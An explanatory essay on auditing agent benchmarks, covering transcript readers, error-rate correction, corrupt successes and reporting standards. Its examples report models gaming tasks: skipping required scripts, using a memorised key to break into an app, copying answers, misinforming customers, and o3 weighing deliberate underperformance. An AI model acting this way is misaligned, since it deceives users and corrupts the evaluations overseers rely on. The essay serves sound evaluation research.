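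When faults are rare, specificity matters most. For GPT-5.4 and the first kind of fault, the 95% confidence interval for specificity is 82% to 86%. Even across this narrow interval, the corrected rate ranges from 4% to 11%.

HackDetect's results show how rough the correction can be. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, its judge caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. It did not flag the other three, which were answers from memory. Correcting for this sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 83% would raise the 67% for Frontier Science to about 84%. The people had found copying in 72% of the runs they labelled. All three figures (67%, 84% and 72%) point to a serious problem, but the 84% could easily be off by ten points because the sample had only 12 genuine solutions.

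### Measuring the error rates

An automated reader's error rate on one test can be badly wrong for another, and conversations seem to be a particular risk. Mohl and colleagues developed their readers without any transcripts in which an agent talks to a user. When they tried the readers on τ²-bench, GPT-5.4 misclassified the ordinary exchange between customer and agent as an information leak, but Sonnet 4.6 did not. Anyone using an automated reader on a multi-turn test should measure its errors on transcripts from that test.

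Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, which people then graded. They weighted the results by group size, as in the example with wins and losses. The unflagged transcripts are essential because only they can show what the reader misses. A usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed faults, so if 10% of episodes are faulty, a random sample would have to contain 1,000 transcripts. Although they oversampled flagged transcripts, Mohl and colleagues confirmed only 62 cases of the first kind of fault and 10 of broken tools.

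Their graders could also see the automated readers' verdicts. Dubois and colleagues advise against this because people may go along with a verdict they would not have reached alone. The true error rates could therefore be higher than those in the table. But the human graders may also have missed faults that the readers correctly flagged, so a disagreement is not necessarily the reader's mistake.

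METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models, 7,179 of them public. Evaluators can use the public transcripts for a first test of whether a reader works at all. The tasks are in software and research, so evaluators still need to check the reader on conversations.

Some simple changes can also improve a reader. Dubois and colleagues recommend having it explain its verdict before giving it and cite the relevant lines, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. They also suggest splitting long transcripts. Mohl and colleagues found that asking about several things at once led to confusion, so using one reader per fault is probably safer. For *guessing*, for example, their reader had to decide both whether the answer was guessable and whether the model had guessed.

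Using two models as readers helps find faults. When Mohl and colleagues counted an episode as flagged if either model flagged it, sensitivity for the first fault rose to 75%, but specificity fell to 80%. This rule suits someone who will read every flagged transcript anyway, but it is a poor choice for estimating how often faults occur.

Evaluators who don't trust a model to grade answers can still use one to grade transcripts, and the stronger reason is that its errors can be measured and corrected for, which a score alone doesn't allow. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gives another reason, that finding a particular behaviour in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but some behaviours are hard to find, as the 17% above shows.

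### Checking steps against known rules

If a game has fixed rules, the evaluator can compare a model's conclusions with the truth at every step. *TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a code-breaking game. The model has to find a three-digit code in which each digit is from 1 to 5. In each round, it proposes a code and submits it to up to three "verifiers", which each return "pass" or "fail". Each verifier tests one hidden rule, such as whether the yellow digit equals the purple one. The model knows only the list of rules that each verifier might be using.

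The program tracks which rules are active, so the model's conclusions can be checked against them. After each reply, the model writes down its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself a language model, extracts the model's conclusions about the verifier, compares them with the true rule, and marks each as correct, incorrect, or not yet narrowed down. In a manual check of 120 outputs, Gemini missed 13.7% of the conclusions, but it almost always reported and judged correctly the ones it found.

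The results show how often a win can rest on a mistake.

| Tested model | Games won after an error it never corrected | Games won with no errors or only corrected ones |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 32% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 91% |

These models are from 2025, and current ones may make fewer errors. Wrong conclusions usually led to a loss, but o4-mini won almost a third of the games in which it drew one. This can happen without cheating. Suppose the active rule is that the yellow digit is even, and the model concludes that the rule is about the blue digit. The code 2-4-3 satisfies both rules, so the model can submit the right code for a wrong reason and still receive full credit for final accuracy.

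Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that models rarely recover from a first mistake. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because they count an error as uncorrected if the model never states another conclusion about that verifier. This was true of 86% of DeepSeek-R1's first errors. The model may have corrected some of them silently or in statements that the extraction missed, but the low win rates suggest that it didn't correct most of them.

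A program could also check the game without reading any reasoning. There are only 125 possible codes, so it can list the ones that remain after each reply. This gives final sufficiency, the measure from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, and shows whether the model submitted its code too early, but not what the model believed about each verifier.

When a game is lost, it is useful to know where the path went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) studies assistants that store an interpretation of each reply. If a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant stores "before 6 p.m.", it has ruled out the right flight, and every later question is wasted. An evaluator who knows the right answer can look for the first stored interpretation that excludes it.

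Without the answer, an evaluator can only estimate which interpretation was wrong. The simplest version of the method counts the candidates that each interpretation rules out on its own. Suppose that after a rejected offer, six flights would fit if only the departure time were wrong, two if only the price were wrong, and none if only the airline were wrong. If exactly one interpretation is wrong and all flights are equally likely, there is a 75% chance that it's the departure time. The full method also allows for several mistakes. In tests with planted errors, it ranked a wrong interpretation first in 74.4% of failed conversations at the highest error rate, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. The ranking is a good way to decide which turn to read first, although in about a quarter of those conversations the top-ranked turn had been interpreted correctly.

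### What written reasoning can prove

TurnBench's checks rely on what the model writes about its own thinking, and that text may leave out whatever actually produced the answer. The visible path of questions, replies and guesses, by contrast, records what happened in the game.

There is good evidence that models can reach an answer without the steps they would write down. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes how a model can combine several facts internally and write only the result. It also describes models that skip the middle step and go from question to answer by association. In one experiment Pan and colleagues cite, performance fell to almost a third once the researchers removed such direct associations. A model that answers by association could still write a neat explanation, but these experiments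 don't show how often that happens. Pan and colleagues treat the honesty of written reasoning as an open question.

Written reasoning isn't mere decoration either. In TurnBench, GPT-4.1 found the code in 5% of games when it could only give answers, and in 63% when it also wrote down its reasoning. It evidently needed the text to keep track of the clues. Pan and colleagues report that writing out steps helps mostly in mathematics and logic, with little benefit for questions of knowledge or common sense. The text is therefore more likely to matter to the answer in a code-breaking game than in, say, a situation puzzle about a blind man, where the model may just recognise the story. (It also means that asking for reasoning changes the score, so results with and without it aren't comparable.)

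An explicit mention of a shortcut in the reasoning is useful evidence, but its absence proves little. In one transcript from Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts and report the labels in the resulting graph. It opened the third script, which contained the labels, and later wrote that the task told it to run the scripts but that it could perhaps get the labels from the third one alone. It never ran any of them. The reasoning shows that the model had correctly identified what the task required, but its actions alone would have been enough to flag the episode.

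In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a web application with a secret key that had not appeared anywhere in the transcript. It wrote that the key was "known". Even without that remark, a reader could have noticed that the key had no source and suspected that the model remembered it. Similarly, an unsupported detail in a guess can be a sign that the model has memorised the puzzle, whatever its reasoning says.

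Reasoning can also contain plans that the model never carries out. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* mentions a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose and then answered honestly. The abandoned plan matters a great deal to someone studying deception, but the score was sound.

When judging a score, it is best to use the written reasoning to decide where to look and to base the verdict on the questions, replies and guesses. If the verdict depends on the reasoning, an evaluator can edit the text and have the model continue, as with the replies about the missing daughter. If "the yellow digit is even" is changed to "the yellow digit is odd" and the model's next proposals stay the same, that sentence probably wasn't guiding them.

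## Correcting the score and reporting it

Once a reader has found invalid successes, the evaluator can count them as failures, exclude them, or rerun those episodes with the fault removed. Suppose a model succeeds in 100 of 200 episodes, and a reader checks all 100 successes and finds 24 invalid ones. When the evaluator reruns those 24 without the fault, the model succeeds in 9.

| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
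|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 100/200 | 50% |
| Count as failures | 76/200 | 38% |
| Exclude | 76/176 | 43.2% |
| Rerun without the fault | (76 + 9)/200 | 42.5% |

As in the puzzle audit, the first two treatments rely on assumptions, either that the model would have lost all 24 or that it would have won them at its usual rate (about 10 wins). A rerun gives an actual result, but a noisy one. The model won 9, but it could easily have won 5 or 13 by luck, which would have made the score 40.5% or 44.5%. Running each of the 24 several times and averaging the results would narrow that range.

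Counting invalid successes as failures or excluding them makes little difference to the score when faults are rare. With two invalid successes instead of 24, the score is 49.0% if they count as failures and 49.5% if they are excluded. CAISI suggests discarding such episodes by hand when rule-breaking is rare, and having the scoring system fail them automatically when it is common. This advice is practical, but who caused the fault matters more than how common it is.

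### Whose fault it was

If the tested model broke a rule stated in its prompt, the episode should count as a failure. Excluding it would reward the model for cheating on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 easy puzzles honestly and gets the solutions to 100 hard ones by breaking the rules. It scores 60% if the hard puzzles are excluded and 30% if they count as failures.

If the answerer volunteered the information, the tested model was not at fault, so rerunning the episode is fairest. If a rerun is too expensive or the model is no longer available, the evaluator can exclude the episode instead. Either way, the evaluator has to treat losses with the same fault the same way. If the answerer also leaked in 10 of the 100 losses, excluding all 34 faulty episodes gives 76/166, or 45.8%, while excluding only the faulty wins gives 43.2%. When comparing models, it is best to exclude the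 same tasks for all of them.

The apple puzzle needs a rerun with a filter on the host's replies, unless the rules forbade the player from asking for the solution. A swapped puzzle needs no rerun, because the model never answered the puzzle it was given. A faulty task needs to be fixed and then rerun for every model.

A leak does not prove that a model's success depended on it. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) tested this dependence by having three small language models answer the same questions with no added source, with a source containing the right answer, and with the same source changed to give a wrong answer. The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one, so their success depended on what the source contained. This gap combines the help from a right answer with the harm from a wrong one. Leaks also hid a difference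 between models. One model led another by 5.0 points without the source, but trailed it by 0.6 when both could read the right answer.

A tester could adapt this to situation puzzles by having the host leak a false explanation. A model that submits it is copying.

Corrections should also restore wins that a model was wrongly denied. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Among other faults, the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%. Better grading explains only part of the gain, but an evaluator who looked only for undeserved wins would have missed all of it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends recording whether each failure lies in the task, the evidence, the grader or the agent.

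Reading only a sample of the successes adds uncertainty. If someone reads 50 of the 100 and finds 12 invalid, the estimate that counts invalid successes as failures is still 38%, but its 95% range runs from about 34% to 42%.

A corrected ranking is not necessarily better. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, studied the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Correcting errors in the tests reordered neighbouring agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. Evaluators can run the same control by removing random wins and counting how often the order changes. In the puzzle audit, Llama-3.1-8B's fall to last place is far too large for such noise to explain.

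### Corrupt successes in customer service

An agent can leave a database in the right state and still mislead the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a success that conceals such a violation. Two such episodes, both from airline tasks in τ-bench, earned full marks. In the first, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the correct flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. In the second, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member.

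Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four axes:

- utility, or whether the agent completed the task
- efficiency, such as the time, tokens and tool calls it used
- interaction quality, such as whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered every question
- procedural integrity, or whether it followed the policy and told the truth about the policy, the data and its own actions.

Six yes/no checks from the last two axes serve as gates. Four cover integrity, and the others cover the customer's wishes and questions. If $U$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $I_1$ to $I_6$ are the results of the checks, the gated score is

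$$U' = U \cdot I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdot I_3 \cdot I_4 \cdot I_5 \cdot I_6$$

A single failed check therefore turns a success into a zero. This applies the first treatment above automatically. GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own. The last column gives the share of successes that failed at least one check.

| Domain | Tested model | Raw success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
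| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored 7 points higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking before gating and 11 points lower afterwards. GPT-5's chance of passing the same retail task in all four runs fell from 58% to 24%, which was still the highest of any model after gating.

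The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on 124. Because there were 50 tasks with four runs each, counting the other seven as successes would raise the gated scores by only 1 to 1.5 points. But the researchers checked only errors that the judge had reported, so the true shares of corrupt successes could be higher if it missed any.

An agent can also fail a gate because of the simulated user's mistake. In one episode, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a ticket or change its date, and offered the simulated user a new booking. The user accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. The judge marked it down for not doing what it had promised. GPT-5 failed another gate anyway, for trying to transfer the user after the user had refused. The episode earned full marks only because the booking never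 happened; any change to the database would have counted as a failure.

None of the six gates covers how well an agent asks questions, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect when a correct action is based on faulty reasoning. A puzzle test would need different gates, such as checks that the model solved the original puzzle, received no leaked solution and had enough information when it answered.

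### Checking whether a recorded score can be trusted

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, leave the benchmark's score unchanged and report four checks beside it:

- The benchmark's own grader gives the same result when they rerun it on the saved output.
- The answer came from work the agent did or material it was meant to use, and the agent didn't copy it from the prompt or make it up.
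- The agent's final claim of success matches what happened.
- Five repeated runs all end in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

A language model labels some of the evidence by majority vote, and fixed rules turn the labels into verdicts. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks and the grader confirmed them. But the agent had copied a value from the prompt when it was supposed to compute its answer, and the five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the pass failed two of the four checks.

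On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, 76 of 180 did (42.2%). The main problems on Agents' Last Exam were results that the grader didn't confirm and answers with no traceable work behind them. On Terminal-Bench, it was instability, which affected 68 passes.

These percentages are not corrected success rates, because a pass can fail a check and still be genuine. Ten of the 84 passes failed a check only because the researchers couldn't rerun the grader offline. The stability check also requires five passes in a row, so an agent that honestly solves a task 80% of the time has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of meeting it.

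The stability check gives different results across sets of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 46% of 50 tasks in one set, but on 25% of 87 tasks, including the same 50, in another. The check also compares the repeats only with one another, so a Gemini 3.6 Flash pass cleared all four checks even though every repeat scored zero.

There is reason to distrust many of the passes without relying much on a model's opinion, though. Rerunning the grader and the agent was enough to reject 50 of the 65 untrusted passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench. Sediqin and colleagues also report each check separately, so a reader who cares about invalid successes can ignore the instability.

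### Whether gates punish good methods

Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced rather than how it got there, because agents regularly find valid methods the designers didn't expect. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing one τ²-bench task even though it found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

This is a good argument against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, but a weaker one against gates that forbid something specific, such as lying to the customer or repeating a leaked solution. In "Sweet Dreams", a player should be free to ask about Braille first or last, but not to ask the host for the explanation. A reasoning test also has to take the path into account, because the path is what it is meant to measure. Although a correctly booked flight is useful however the agent booked it, a correct explanation copied from the host is not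 evidence of reasoning.

Even a gate that only forbids things can be too broad. On a cybersecurity test, CAISI told models not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability. It considered downloading the software's source code reasonable, so it rewrote the rule to allow this. Policies can also be unclear. Cao found support for more than one answer in the seven airline tasks, and a judge given only one reading will penalise a model that chose another.

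Gating also adds the grader's errors to the score, and these lower the scores of good models most. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of sound wins, a model with 160 sound wins in 200 episodes loses 4 points, while a model with 40 loses only 1. Having a person confirm each flagged win before it changes the score removes most of these errors. At five minutes per win, checking the 24 in the example would take two hours. Someone should also read a sample of the unflagged wins.

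### Comparing models with people

Critics have questioned whether people can solve situation puzzles in a reasonable time, and Dong and colleagues suggest recording human games to find out. Zhang and colleagues did this for TurnBench's code-breaking game, recruiting five people who had never played it and showing them the same text as the models. In the harder "Nightmare" version, each verifier secretly gives another verifier's reply, and the player has to work out which verifier it came from.

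| Player | Classic games won | Mean turns per win | Nightmare games won | Mean turns per win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five people | 96% | 20 | 94.2% | 38 |
| o4-mini (high) | 81.5% | 16 | 11.1% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 13 | 17.8% | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.0% | 13 | 6.7% | 12 |

The paper's abstract gives human accuracy as 100%, but that was the best participant's score. The models date from 2025, so the gap between human and model scores may be out of date. The human results are still useful because they show that beginners can solve these games with the information available, so impossible tasks can't explain a model's low score on Nightmare.

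The turn counts are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues treat fewer turns as a sign of better reasoning, yet people took more turns than the models and won more often. Part of the difference in turns comes from averaging only over wins, because the models won fewer of the hard games. But people may also have been more accurate because they kept checking, in which case rewarding short games would penalise good play.

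Five players can show that a task is solvable, but they are too few to set a human norm. If all five fail, the puzzle may be hard rather than unsolvable. Anthropic recommends a check that takes less work, which is to give every task a reference solution that passes all its graders. For a situation puzzle, a reference solution shows only that the grader accepts the right explanation. Only a human game, or at least a written series of questions, can show that a player can reach that explanation from yes/no replies.

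It is better to judge a model's path by whether the model obtained its information fairly, used its questions well and knew enough to answer than by how closely the path matches a human transcript. A program could play the code-breaking game by listing every combination of codes and rules and crossing out those that the replies contradict. People don't play like that, but it is excellent reasoning. People also have bad reasoning habits, as Wason's experiment with number triples showed.

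### The five proposed standards

Dong and colleagues end their audit with five standards for new tests. They did not build a test that follows these standards, so most of the evidence comes from other work.

| Proposed standard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Use diverse metrics, including measures of questioning | Good. Final sufficiency exposed lucky guesses that accuracy counted as successes. |
| Sample reasoning paths and have people inspect them | Strong. Transcripts exposed the invalid wins in the puzzle audit and the corrupt successes on τ-bench. |
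| Compare models with people | Good for showing that a task is solvable, weak as a guide to how a model should reason. |
| Work with psychologists | Indirect. Wason's experiment led to a useful test for language models, but this doesn't show that psychologists improve tests in general. |
| Vary the questions to prevent memorisation | Sensible but untested in the puzzle audit, where memorisation remained a suspicion. |

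Inspection should come first if resources are limited, because it can also reveal which other metrics a test needs. Human games are expensive, and Dong and colleagues accept that a test with human results may have to be smaller. It is reasonable to accept a smaller test in order to check solvability, but similar models are then harder to tell apart.

### What to report

Of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, none met all their reporting criteria, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. CAISI recommends publishing transcripts, or at least the test's configuration and the method of review. A results table for a multi-turn reasoning test should come with the following:

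- **Outcome:** the raw score, the number of episodes and runs per task, the turn limit, and whether the first, last or any correct guess counts.
- **Floor:** the same model's score without questions, and the score of a player that does nothing.
- **Final sufficiency:** the share of episodes in which the replies settled the answer, or the closest available substitute.
- **Endings by type:** the numbers of justified answers, early guesses, surrenders and cut-offs, with format errors listed separately.
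- **Answerer faults:** how often the answerer helped or hurt the tested model, in wins and in losses.
- **Transcripts read:** how many, how the evaluators chose them, who or what read them, and the reader's measured error rates.
- **Corrected score:** the treatment and the number of episodes it changed, next to the raw score. In the example, this would be "50% raw, 42.5% after rerunning 24 invalid successes".
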